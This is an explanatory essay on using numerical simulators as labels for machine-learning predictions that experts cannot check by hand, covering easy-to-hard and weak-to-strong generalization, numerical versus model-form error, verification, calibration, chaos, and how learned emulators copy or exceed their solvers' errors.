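# Simulator labels for scientific predictions that no expert can check by hand

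## Why simulators are used to label cases beyond expert reach

A numerical simulator is a program that computes an approximate answer from stated physical equations. Weather services use simulators to produce forecasts, chemists use them to estimate the energies of molecules, and engineers use them to work out how linked mechanical parts will move. Simulators can also produce labels for machine learning. A machine-learning model learns from examples, and each example has a label, which is the answer that the training procedure treats as correct. People traditionally wrote the labels, but a simulator can produce them in almost any quantity, including for cases that no expert could work out by hand. A simulator label is a simulator's answer that someone uses as the correct answer in training or testing.

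Simulator labels are appealing because people struggle to check a model's answers on hard cases. They can reliably label easy cases and train a model on them, but they also want to use the model on harder cases and know whether its answers are right. Checking those answers requires correct answers to the hard cases, and if people had those, they would probably have trained the model on them already. Hiring better experts helps only to a point. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites specialised physics problems with objective answers that PhD holders and PhD students can get wrong as often as 40% of the time.

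### Training on easy cases

Easy-to-hard generalization means training a model on cases that people can label reliably and testing it on cases that they can't. In practice, researchers have had to use substitutes for the cases people can't label. They take questions with known answers, classify some as hard, and keep the answers to the hard ones out of the training data.

Hase and colleagues tested language models on questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They compared three versions of the same model on the hard questions: one given only easy examples, one given correctly labelled hard examples, and one given no examples. The version given easy examples usually closed between 70% and 100% of the performance gap between the other two. The result held for models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

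*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in competition mathematics. The problems were sorted into five levels, and the models were trained on solutions to levels 1 to 3 only. The larger model then solved 32.2% of a test set covering all five levels, compared with 35.4% after training on solutions from every level. Adding a second model to grade solutions improved the results. The grader was also trained only on easy problems, but judging a solution tends to be easier than producing one, and its grades remained useful on the hard problems. When the grader ranked 1,024 attempts at each problem, the larger model reached 52.5%. Part of that gain comes from having many attempts, since a plain majority vote over 256 attempts already reached 46.0% in one of the training set-ups.

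In other experiments, training transferred less well across difficulty levels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained models on easy chess puzzles and found that they did about as well on puzzles rated above 2000 as they had with no puzzle training, or slightly worse. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to divide each of six datasets into ten difficulty bands, then trained models on one band at a time and tested them on the rest. Training helped most on neighbouring bands, and models sometimes did worse on distant bands than they had with no training.

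Some of this disagreement is probably about the meaning of "hard". Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, and Kordi and colleagues found that such measures track difficulty for models poorly. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in a set of grade-school arithmetic problems and at −0.08 in a set of competition problems. A college question that is no harder for a model than a high-school one is a weak test. The training method may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy planning problems helped on harder ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce given answers), which is the method Kordi and colleagues used. A good test needs cases that are too hard for people to label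 and hard enough for models that a correct answer is an achievement.

People can solve all the problems in these experiments, including the level 5 mathematics problems, for which somebody wrote an answer key. Hase and colleagues also count a problem as "hard" if experts know a reliable method for getting the answer but the method is expensive or noisy, as with a scientific experiment. Simulators are most useful for problems of this kind, which school questions and trivia hardly include.

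### When the labels contain errors

In easy-to-hard experiments, only the easy cases have labels, and those labels are assumed to be correct. In weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable supervisor labels all the cases, including the hard ones, and gets some of them wrong. The question is whether a more capable model trained on those labels can outperform its supervisor. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, regard the supervisor's mistakes as the most important difference between the two problems.

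Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in December 2023, along with the usual measure of success. They were concerned with a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody could test that situation directly, so they had a small language model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels as a ceiling for comparison.

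Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the large model covers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Each term is a score on the same test, marked against correct labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% after training on correct labels and 75% after training on the supervisor's labels. Then PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 1 would mean that the large model did as well with the supervisor's labels as with correct ones. A large model that copied its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, would score 60% and have a PGR of 0.

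Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. They recovered nearly 80% after changing the training to reinforce GPT-4's confident answers even where these contradicted the supervisor. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

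PGR can overstate the supervisor's contribution. Suppose the large model in the example already scored 74% before training on the task. The supervisor's labels then raised its score by only one point, to 75%, but PGR is still 0.5. To avoid this problem, Hase and colleagues start their own ratio, the supervision gap recovered, from the untrained strong model's score, which in the example gives (75 − 74) / (90 − 74), or about 0.06. Sun and colleagues used neither ratio because some of their models trained on easy problems beat the ones trained on everything, so the score from training on everything wasn't an upper limit.

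A more basic limitation is that nobody can compute PGR without correct labels for the test cases. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that such labels won't exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Recent work still depends on them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to search for better training methods. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat preferences, where two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week. A server scored the agents' submissions against correct labels that the agents never saw. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and gave no significant gain when the company tried it on a production model. A good score in one domain is therefore weak evidence about another, which is a reason to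 want correct labels in the domain that matters. The research group EleutherAI reached a similar view after its own replication, in which results varied strongly between datasets. It concluded that even when a model generalizes well, someone has to verify this using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### What a simulator supplies

In a post on the forum LessWrong about supervising capable AI systems, the researcher Ansh observes that the problems people can check aren't systematically easier than the ones they can't. Some fields have had more work, for reasons unrelated to how hard they are. A researcher can therefore look for a domain that is as difficult as the one of interest but allows checking. Physics is a good place to look, because people often know the governing equations even when they can't solve them by hand.

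An expert can write down the equations, read the program, and compare its output with the few cases that have known answers. The computer then does the arithmetic, which may take billions of steps. The expert vouches for the procedure, but couldn't have produced the answer to a particular hard case themselves and usually couldn't tell by looking at it if it was wrong.

When a block slides down a wedge that is itself free to slide across the floor, each affects the other's motion, so one has to solve for both motions together. A good physics student can do this, but the algebra gets long when several more blocks hang from pulleys. For three bodies moving under each other's gravity, there is no general formula for their paths. A simulator handles all of these cases the same way. It computes the forces at one instant, moves everything forward by a small time step, and repeats.

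Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, generated random scenes of coupled bodies in the MuJoCo simulator and used the results to write questions, such as what a certain block's velocity is after 3 seconds. They discarded about 15% of the questions because a simplified version of the scene gave the same answer. They then trained language models on the rest, adding no human-written physics answers at this stage. On 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, one model with 32 billion parameters improved from 19.8% to 25.2%. That is only about four more problems, but all five models they tested improved by similar amounts. This suggests that training on simulator labels can improve performance outside the simulator. Olympiad problems come with worked solutions, though, so the result doesn't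 settle anything about cases beyond human reach.

Chemists want to know a molecule's energy because it helps determine which shapes of the molecule are stable and which reactions release heat. They have good intuitions about which of two molecules is more stable, but they can't get an accurate energy by looking at a drawing. Calculating it is hard because the electrons all repel each other, so the quantum equation that governs them has to treat them together. Water has ten electrons with three coordinates each, so the solution is a function of thirty variables, and tabulating it at ten values per variable would take 10^30 numbers. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation of the energy of electrons in molecules and solids, avoids this problem by working with the density of the electrons, which is a function of only three variables. DFT is the usual source of labels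 in chemistry.

Meteorologists know most of the equations needed to forecast the weather in five days well, including those for moving air, heat and water, but the atmosphere is huge and small differences grow quickly. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and calculates how wind, pressure, temperature and humidity change in each cell over the next few minutes. With ten-minute steps, a five-day forecast takes 720 rounds of calculation. An experienced forecaster can make a sensible prediction about tomorrow from a chart, but cannot do anything close to that calculation. Weather is a useful example because anyone can check the forecast against temperature measurements five days later.

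### Three quantities

These examples involve three different numbers that are easy to confuse. The true value, T, is what a perfect measurement of the real system would give. The simulator label, S, is the simulator's output. M is the output of the learned model, a machine-learning model trained wholly or partly on simulator labels.

| Case | T | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled bodies | speed of the real block after 3 seconds | speed that the physics simulator computes | speed that the learned model predicts |
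| Molecule | the molecule's actual energy | energy from a DFT calculation | energy that the learned model predicts |
| Weather | actual temperature at a place in five days | temperature in the simulator's forecast | temperature in the learned model's forecast |

Researchers often call S "ground truth". *PhySimCode* (2026), a benchmark in which models must reconstruct simulation code from video, uses the phrase "ground-truth data" for the output of its simulators. That is reasonable when the question is about the simulated scene, but when it is about a real block on a real wedge, S is only an estimate of T, because the equations and their solution are approximate. Simulator labels therefore don't exactly match either kind of experiment. They cover the hard cases, as an easy-to-hard test requires, but they contain errors, as a weak supervisor's labels do.

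Prabhudesai and colleagues counted a model's answer as correct when it came within 5% of the simulator's value. If the simulator gives a block's speed as 5.0 metres per second, a model that answers 5.1 is marked correct whether the real block would move at 5.1 or at 4.6. In many of the cases where simulator labels would be most useful, the simulator's value and the model's answer are the only two numbers anyone has, so even when they agree, no one can check them against the true value.

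## How a simulator computes a label and where errors enter

Suppose someone takes a steel bar out of an oven, leaves it in a room, and wants a label for the temperature at its centre an hour later. A simulator takes several steps to get from the equations to that number, and each step can add to the label error. Some of this is numerical error, which would disappear if the computer solved the stated problem perfectly, and the rest is model-form error, which would remain.

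### From the equations to a number

The people who write the simulator first choose equations. For the bar, they would probably assume that heat flows through the steel from hotter parts to colder ones, and that it leaves the surface at a rate proportional to how much hotter the surface is than the air. These assumptions leave out the heat the bar radiates and its warming of the surrounding air. Solving the equations exactly would not remove the resulting error, which is called model-form error. Most of the approximations in DFT also enter at this step.

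The equations contain parameters, such as how well this steel conducts heat and how readily its surface loses heat to the air. The user looks up the first in a table, perhaps for a slightly different steel, and guesses the second or adjusts it to fit measurements. The simulator also needs a starting state. The user might set the whole bar to 200 °C, although the ends were a little cooler. Errors in the parameters and the starting state would remain even if the equations were solved exactly, so they count as model-form error here. Weather simulators have the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere when a forecast starts.

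No computer can store the temperature at every point in the bar, so the program divides the bar into a grid of cells, stores one temperature for each, and moves forward in time steps of perhaps a second. Within each cell and each step, it treats changing quantities as constant or as changing in a simple way. This approximation causes numerical error, which shrinks as the cells and steps get smaller.

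The grid can affect model-form error too. Many clouds are smaller than one cell of a weather simulator, so the program uses a formula for their average effect on the cell. That formula is part of the chosen equations, but its accuracy depends on cell size, so refining the grid changes both kinds of error.

Many methods make each cell's new temperature depend on its neighbours' new temperatures, so the program has to solve thousands of equations together. It usually starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly until the changes become small enough. If the steel conducts heat differently at different temperatures, the program may also replace a curved relationship with a straight line at each step, which is called linearization. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) lists the grid, the time step, linearization and stopping the iteration early as the four sources of error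 in a numerical solver, and notes that these errors can accumulate or interact over time.

Finally, the program interpolates between cells and time steps to get the temperature at the requested place and time, then rounds it. This adds a numerical error that is usually small. A programming mistake can introduce an error at any of these steps, which also counts as numerical error because the program no longer solves the intended equations.

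The same choices determine the training data. In *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, Köhler (2026) describes how researchers fix the equations, the numerical method, the resolution and the time step, then draw many starting states and run the solver from each one. A wrong value for the steel's conductivity would therefore affect every label in the data set. Köhler also describes how people deliberately reduce the computation a simulation needs, either by simplifying the equations or by using a coarse grid or ending an iteration early. Simplifying the equations adds model-form error, and the other shortcuts add numerical error. Either error can be large in a label because someone accepted it to reduce computation.

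### A worked example

If the bar is small, its temperature is nearly the same throughout and the program can do without a grid. Let y be the bar's temperature above that of the room, as a fraction of what it was at the start, and let t be the time in hours. Suppose the simulator's equation is

y' = −y, with y(0) = 1,

where y' is the rate at which y changes. A bar that starts 100 degrees above room temperature then cools at 100 degrees an hour at first and more slowly later. The exact solution at t = 1 is e^(−1), or about 0.368, so after an hour the bar is 36.8 degrees above room temperature.

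Most useful equations have no exact solution that anyone can write down, so simulators approximate. Euler's method, the simplest, assumes the rate of change stays constant during each time step. With steps of 0.5, the bar loses half its remaining excess temperature in each step, so y goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. This is too low because the cooling slows during each step, but the method keeps using the rate from the start of the step. With steps of 0.25 the answer is 0.75^4, or 0.316, and with steps of 0.125 it is 0.875^8, or 0.344.

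These answers are heading towards 0.368, and their pattern makes it possible to estimate where they will end up. When the steps are small, the error of Euler's method is nearly proportional to the step size. Write A(h) for the answer with steps of size h, and A for the exact solution. Then, for some unknown constant c,

A(h) ≈ A + ch and A(h/2) ≈ A + ch/2.

Doubling the second and subtracting the first eliminates c:

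A ≈ 2A(h/2) − A(h).

This is Richardson extrapolation. The two finest runs give 2 × 0.3436 − 0.3164 = 0.3708, which is within 0.003 of the exact solution. The two runs take 12 steps in total, whereas Euler's method alone would need more than 60 to get as close. The difference between the two runs, 0.027, is also a fair estimate of the finer run's error, which is actually 0.024. Both the extrapolated value and the error estimate can be calculated without knowing the exact solution.

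The estimate depends on the error shrinking at the expected rate, which a third run can check. For Euler's method, each halving of the step should roughly halve the change in the answer. In the example, the answer rises by 0.066 and then by 0.027, a ratio of 2.4. With steps of 0.0625, it rises by another 0.012, and the ratio falls to 2.2. If the ratio varies erratically instead of settling near 2, the steps are still too large or the program has a mistake.

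Refinement takes a lot of computing time in larger problems. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the time step often has to be halved too, which makes the calculation take about 16 times as long. So people often produce large sets of labels at a resolution they know is too coarse.

### When refinement leads to the wrong number

Now suppose that the room has a draught, which the simulator's equation leaves out, and the real bar cools according to y' = −1.1y. The true value at t = 1 is T = e^(−1.1), or about 0.333. The label error is then the sum of two parts:

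S − T = (S − exact solution) + (exact solution − T).

The first part is the numerical error and the second is the model-form error.

| Time step | Label S | Numerical error | Model-form error | Label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.118 | +0.035 | −0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.316 | −0.051 | +0.035 | −0.016 |
| 0.125 | 0.344 | −0.024 | +0.035 | +0.011 |
| Exact solution | 0.368 | 0 | +0.035 | +0.035 |

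Smaller steps reduce the numerical error but not the model-form error, so the labels converge on the wrong value, 0.368. The label from steps of 0.125 is about three times as close to the true value as the model's exact solution is. Leaving the draught out of the model makes the simulated bar cool too slowly, and Euler's method partly offsets this by making it cool too fast.

Someone with a good measurement of this bar could easily be misled. If they tried different step sizes and kept the one that fitted best, they might settle on six equal steps, which give 0.335. The simulator would then look accurate to within 0.002, although its equation is wrong by 10%. If they then labeled a thinner bar that cools twice as fast, with a rate of 2 in the simulator and 2.2 in reality, six steps would give 0.088, but the true value is 0.111. The numerical and model-form errors nearly canceled for the first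 bar, but for this one the numerical error is about twice as large.

With another reasonable method, the numerical and model-form errors can add instead of cancelling. Backward Euler uses the rate at the end of each step rather than at the beginning. With steps of 0.125 it gives 0.390, a numerical error of +0.022, which brings the label error to +0.057. People use such methods because ordinary Euler becomes unstable when the steps are too large for the problem. For a bar with a cooling rate of 10, ordinary Euler with steps of 0.25 would multiply y by −1.5 at each step and give 5.06 after an hour, when the exact solution is almost zero. Backward Euler is an implicit method. Koehler and Thuerey explain that implicit methods often allow larger steps but produce more numerical diffusion, an artificial smoothing of sharp features.

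A refinement study can therefore measure the numerical error, but it gives no information about the draught. Comparing the label with a measurement of the real bar gives only the combined error from all sources. Anyone who wants to know whether a simulator will still be accurate on a different case needs both the refinement study and the measurement.

### Verification and validation

Engineers use the term verification for checking whether a program solves its equations correctly. This includes looking for programming mistakes, comparing the program's results with exact solutions, and estimating the numerical error by refinement. Validation means checking whether the equations are right for the system and the purpose, which requires measurements.

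Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that verification can be done with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck. This fits the example, where a few extra runs settled the numerical error but nothing inside the computer could have revealed the draught. Simulator labels therefore look most trustworthy where they are least needed, because cases with plenty of measurements for validation already have another source of labels.

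In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, published in *Science*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) make the stronger claim that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They use "verify" in its everyday sense of showing that something is true, which is much more demanding than the engineers' sense. They accept that people may be able to verify the mathematical parts of a program, but they object to concluding from this that the model correctly describes the world.

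Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a proof in logic, the stated premises determine the result, while in an open system something outside the description can change it. Natural systems are open, and so are models of them. A groundwater simulator needs a value for how easily water passes through the rock in every cell, but hydrologists measure this at only a few places and at scales much smaller than a cell. To know the values everywhere, they would have to dig up the whole region. The measurements also rest on assumptions about the instruments and the rock.

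When such a model disagrees with the data, its users know that something is wrong but may not know which assumption is at fault. Agreement is harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel unnoticed, as they did for the bar. Concluding that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a man stays at home whenever it rains, finding him at home doesn't prove that it is raining.

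Oreskes and colleagues also criticise a common way that hydrologists test models. Hydrologists adjust the parameters to fit one part of the data and then compare the model with the other part, which they call verification. The model usually matches the second part poorly, so they adjust the parameters again, and they have then used both parts for fitting. The paper cites, in a note, a review of five later checks on supposedly validated groundwater models. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. In some cases the modellers had fitted the parameters to a few years of data that did not cover the range of natural conditions.

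Oreskes and colleagues accept that the logical part of the argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it gives no particular reason to distrust a simulator more than any other application of physics. They also say that observations can confirm a model to a degree, and that the model becomes more probable as the observations grow in number and variety. That would satisfy many modellers, who only want a simulator that is good enough for a stated purpose. Some of the dispute is about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996) noted that ecologists had variously described it as essential, possible and impossible.

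The practical part matters more for labels. Successful comparisons support a new label only if the assumptions that mattered in the old cases still hold in the new one. This can fail when errors that cancelled in the old cases no longer cancel in the new one. How much this matters depends on the system. A single molecule in a vacuum is close to a closed system, because little outside it affects its energy and physicists know the underlying equation very well. A river basin or the atmosphere is much more open.

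### Estimating the discrepancy from measurements

If people have some measurements, they might try to estimate the model-form error and correct for it. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed an influential way to do this. People had usually calibrated a simulator by adjusting its parameters until the output fitted the measurements, and had then used the fitted simulator as though it were right. Kennedy and O'Hagan added a term for what the simulator gets wrong even with its best parameters. In simplified form,

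z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here z is a measurement made under conditions x, η(x, θ) is the simulator's output with parameters θ, δ(x) is the discrepancy between the simulator and reality, and ε is measurement noise. Nobody knows the shape of δ, so Kennedy and O'Hagan represent it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown curve. The usual form assumes that similar conditions have similar discrepancies. Its estimate follows the data near the measurements and returns to an average value, usually zero, far from them.

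O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, explains what the discrepancy term does with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator assumes that the work is βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction reduces the work to 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). If someone fits β without a discrepancy term, using efforts between 0.1 and 4, more data bring the estimate closer to 0.565 and make them more confident in that wrong value. Using efforts between 2 and 6 gives 0.529 instead, because the best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

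A second example in the same slides is closer to the problem of labelling hard cases. An object in a hot liquid warms up and then cools as the liquid cools. The simulator has two adjustable parameters and a slightly wrong formula. O'Hagan fitted it to 91 measurements from early in the process, up to time 1, and used it to predict the peak temperature. The predicted peak was 19.4 at time 5.0, but the true peak was 12.2 at time 2.2. The temperature error was almost five times the method's estimated uncertainty.

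The discrepancy term solves part of this problem. For the machine, it gives good predictions between the measured efforts, and more data improves them. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this example in detail and found that predictions within the range of the data were correct once they included the term. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, describe the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the real system's response.

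Beyond the measured range it is much less reliable, because we cannot separate the parameters from the discrepancy using the data. At an effort of 1.5 the machine does 0.907 units of work. The true efficiency of 0.65 gives 0.975, which a discrepancy of −0.068 corrects. The wrong efficiency of 0.565 gives 0.848, which a discrepancy of +0.059 corrects equally well. The same is true at every measured point, so for any value of β some discrepancy curve fits the data perfectly. Statisticians say β and δ are not identifiable.

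The two versions agree wherever there are measurements and can disagree elsewhere. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to zero, leaving only the fitted simulator's prediction. At an effort of 20, the machine does 6.5 units of work, while the simulator predicts 13 with the true efficiency and 11.3 with the fitted one. The true efficiency gives a worse prediction because the fitted value accounts for a little of the friction.

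According to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018), statisticians raised this objection in the discussion published with the paper that introduced the method. One response is to define the best parameter as the one that brings the simulator closest to the measurements, which gives a unique answer in most cases. However, Li and Xiong (2026) point out in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* that this value need not be the physically correct one, and that predictions outside the measured range may still be unreliable.

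Another response is to use knowledge that isn't in the data. O'Hagan specified that the machine's discrepancy is zero when there is no effort and becomes more negative as effort increases, as anyone who understands friction would expect. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they included realistic information of this kind. Li and Xiong instead fix the average discrepancy over chosen parts of the measured range. They report accurate predictions of how mirrors for chip-making machines behave at temperatures well above those in the data, and say that existing methods largely fail at such extrapolation. When nothing better is available, they set those averages to zero by default, so the user still has to supply a belief about the simulator's errors.

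Measurements on easy cases can correct the simulator's labels on similar cases. Extending the correction to hard cases requires knowing why the simulator is wrong, and someone who knew that in enough detail could probably improve its equations.

### When a single trajectory stops being a label

In the bar example, a small error in the starting temperature stays small, but in a chaotic system, a small difference between two starting states grows roughly exponentially until the later states are unrelated. The atmosphere is chaotic, and three bodies moving under each other's gravity often are too.

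A very simple rule can produce chaos. One such rule takes a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). If x starts at 0.2, the next two values are 0.64 and 0.92, and after eight steps x is 0.402. If x starts at 0.201, the next two values are almost the same, but after eight steps x is 0.129. The rule is exact and involves no chance, so the whole difference comes from the 0.001 at the start.

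Exponential error growth limits how far ahead a simulator can label. If an error doubles every τ days, an initial error e grows to the largest acceptable error E after about τ × log2(E/e) days. For example, a temperature error that starts at 0.1 degrees and doubles every two days reaches an acceptable limit of 3.2 degrees after five doublings, or ten days. Halving the initial error gains two days, and making it a thousand times smaller gains about twenty.

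Numerical errors grow in the same way, since an error made during the first step is much like an error in the starting state. Past the horizon, each reduction in the time step leads to a very different result, so the results don't converge and Richardson extrapolation fails. Even rounding in the last decimal place eventually matters. The output still looks like a valid label, with as many digits as any other. A simple precaution is to run the simulator twice from slightly different starting states and discard everything after the two runs separate. This finds the horizon for errors of that size, but a real forecast starts with larger errors and becomes useless sooner.

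A simulator can often get statistics right even when it gets individual trajectories wrong. Under the rule above, almost every starting number gives a sequence with a long-run average of 0.5 and about a tenth of its values above 0.975. Similarly, a climate simulator can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day thirty years from now, but it may give a useful estimate of how often it will rain there in June. Such a label needs a long run or many short ones, because a statistic from a small sample is noisy.

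Statistical labels still contain model-form error. If the simulator uses 3.9 instead of the correct 4 in the rule, its values can never exceed 3.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.975 after the first step. It would label the highest tenth of the real values as impossible, however long it ran.

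## Which simulator errors a learned model copies

Training compares a model's outputs with simulator labels, never with true values. The model still copies only some of the label errors in full, because others average out. In a few experiments, the model was more accurate than the simulator that produced its labels.

### Random and systematic errors

Most models of physical systems learn by minimizing squared error. The training procedure takes the difference between the model's output and the label for each example, squares it, and adjusts the model to make the average of the squares smaller. Suppose that several examples have the same input, so the model has to give the same output m for all of them, but their labels S₁, S₂ and so on differ. Write S̄ for the average label. Then

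average of (m − Sᵢ)² = (m − S̄)² + average of (Sᵢ − S̄)².

The last term is the spread of the labels, which the model can't change. The term before it is zero when m = S̄, so the model does best when it outputs the average label for that input, which statisticians call the conditional mean.

Suppose the true value is 10, and two simulators each supply four labels for it.

| Simulator | Labels | Typical label error | Model's output after training | Model's error |
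|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 9, 7, 12 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 0 |
| B | 11.4, 11.6, 11.5, 11.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 | +1.5 |

Simulator B's labels are closer to the true value on average and vary much less, but they produce the worse model. Simulator A's errors cancel because its labels fall on both sides of 10. They cancel exactly in this example. Usually some error remains after averaging, but it shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Errors with a typical size of 2.1 leave about 0.2 after 100 labels and 0.02 after 10,000. Simulator B leaves an error of 1.5 however many labels it supplies.

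Simulator labels can contain random errors even though most simulators give the same answer every time they run on the same input. Some simulators use random numbers, and others estimate a statistic from a short run, such as average June rainfall from a single simulated year. An iteration that stops early can also leave errors that vary erratically between almost identical inputs. A model whose output changes smoothly will average over these errors, but a large model trained for a long time on few examples can memorize each label, including its random error.

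Systematic errors are more common in simulators, and they are usually as easy to learn as the physics. For example, four steps of Euler's method give the small steel bar a temperature of (1 − k/4)^4 after an hour, where k is the cooling rate, while the exact solution is e^(−k). At k = 2, the label is 0.063 instead of 0.135. Both formulas are smooth curves, and a model trained on the labels will fit the wrong one, more closely as labels are added. Model-form errors behave the same way, since a simulator that leaves out the draught leaves it out of every label. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) describes the output of a solver (the part of a simulator that solves the equations) as two superimposed signals, the physical evolution and the solver's numerical signature. The training objective does not separate them.

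### Errors that training adds

Even perfect labels can lead to a flawed model. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the model's input doesn't contain enough information to tell which. Winds will be 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. A model that picks one town is right half the time and wrong by 20 at both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A model that predicts 20 for both towns is always wrong by 10, so its average squared error is 100. Training on squared error therefore favours a forecast of moderate wind in both towns, although that never happens. On a map, the forecast looks like a smoothed and weakened storm.

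No label contained this error. A deterministic simulator can produce only one next state from a complete state, so several futures are possible only if the model's input leaves something out. The input might omit details smaller than a grid cell, or differences too small to record that grow over a long forecast.

A smoothed forecast can also be a copied error, because many implicit solvers smooth sharp features themselves. It is hard to tell from the forecast alone whether the smoothing came from the solver or from uncertainty about the future. Retraining the same model on labels from a finer simulator can show which, because it should remove most of the smoothing copied from the coarse solver but not the smoothing caused by uncertainty.

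The design of a network can add errors too. A Fourier neural operator (FNO) is a network that treats a field, such as temperature along a line, as a sum of waves. Köhler explains that FNOs usually keep only the 12 to 20 longest waves in each layer, which smooths the output. Other parts of the network can restore some fine detail. Emulators also run on their own output, so a small error at one step changes the input to the next, and after many steps the emulator may reach states unlike any in its training data. Common remedies are to train on several steps at once or to add a little noise to the training inputs.

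If the network's own errors are large, small simulator errors hardly matter. Köhler describes experiments on models that combine a network with an iterative solver that runs during training. Training began with very few solver iterations, and the procedure added more only when accuracy stopped improving. The models became as accurate as those trained with a fully converged solver, and training them took up to 86% fewer iterations in total. The networks' errors were around 1%, far larger than the tolerance normally set for a solver. Köhler treats the accuracy of the solver that generates the training data as a separate, open question.

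### How an emulator can beat its solver

An emulator trained to copy a coarse solver should, one would think, be no more accurate than the solver. Koehler and Thuerey found exceptions. They trained emulators only on a coarse solver's output, without any finer data or added physics, and then compared both the emulator and the solver with a finer reference. They define the superiority ratio after t time steps as

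ξ(t) = (emulator's error after t steps) / (solver's error after t steps).

Both errors are distances from the finer reference, averaged over many starting states. If the ratio is below 1, the emulator is more accurate than the solver that produced its training data. For t greater than 1, the emulator repeatedly takes its own output as its next input, which is called a rollout.

Koehler and Thuerey name two ways an emulator can be more accurate than its solver. In state-space superiority, the emulator does better on starting states unlike those in its training data, and the ratio ξ can be below 1 after a single step. In autoregressive superiority, the emulator starts from familiar states and is no more accurate than the solver after one step, so ξ(1) is at least 1, but the ratio drops below 1 later in a long rollout.

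Their simplest example is advection, in which a pattern moves at a constant speed without changing shape, like dye carried by a steady stream. On a grid, the Courant number is the number of cells the pattern moves in one time step. If it is 1, each cell's exact new value is the old value of its upstream neighbour.

The coarse solver uses the implicit upwind scheme, which at this Courant number sets a cell's new value to the average of its own old value and its upstream neighbour's new value. The neighbour's new value depends in turn on the cell beyond it, so each new value is half the cell's own old value, plus a quarter of its neighbour's, an eighth of the next one's, and so on. The pattern spreads out over many cells and lags behind where it should be.

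The emulator is much simpler. Its only two parameters are the weights it gives to the old values of a cell and its upstream neighbour. Its training data contain only waves that repeat every 8 cells, which Koehler and Thuerey call relative mode 1/8. A wave's height and position after one step are two numbers, so two weights are enough to match the solver exactly at this wavelength. Koehler and Thuerey's formulas give weights of 0.270 for the cell and 0.460 for its neighbour.

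The table shows how one step affects waves of different lengths. A perfect method would keep each wave's amplitude, or height, at 1 and move the wave by 1 cell.

| Wavelength | Relative mode | Amplitude, solver | Amplitude, emulator | Cells moved, solver | Cells moved, emulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cells | 1/16 | 0.876 | 0.717 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 8 cells (training) | 1/8 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
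| 4 cells | 1/4 | 0.447 | 0.534 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 2 cells | 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0 | 1.00 |

At the training wavelength, the emulator copies the solver's error in full and loses 32% of the wave's height in one step. On waves 4 cells long, it is more accurate than the solver in both height and position, with a superiority ratio for amplitude of (1 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.447), or 0.84. On waves 16 cells long, the ratio is about 2.3, because the solver is fairly accurate on long waves and the emulator shrinks them nearly as much as short ones. The solver leaves a flat pattern unchanged, but the emulator shrinks it by 27% per step because its two weights add to 0.73.

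The emulator's amplitude is better than the solver's only for wavelengths between about 2.8 and 8 cells. For the shortest wave the grid can hold, its amplitude is worse, although it moves the wave by the right distance. The emulator's advantage also shrinks during a rollout. After five steps, the solver has reduced the 4-cell wave to 1.8% of its original height and the emulator to 4.3%, so the ratio is already 0.97.

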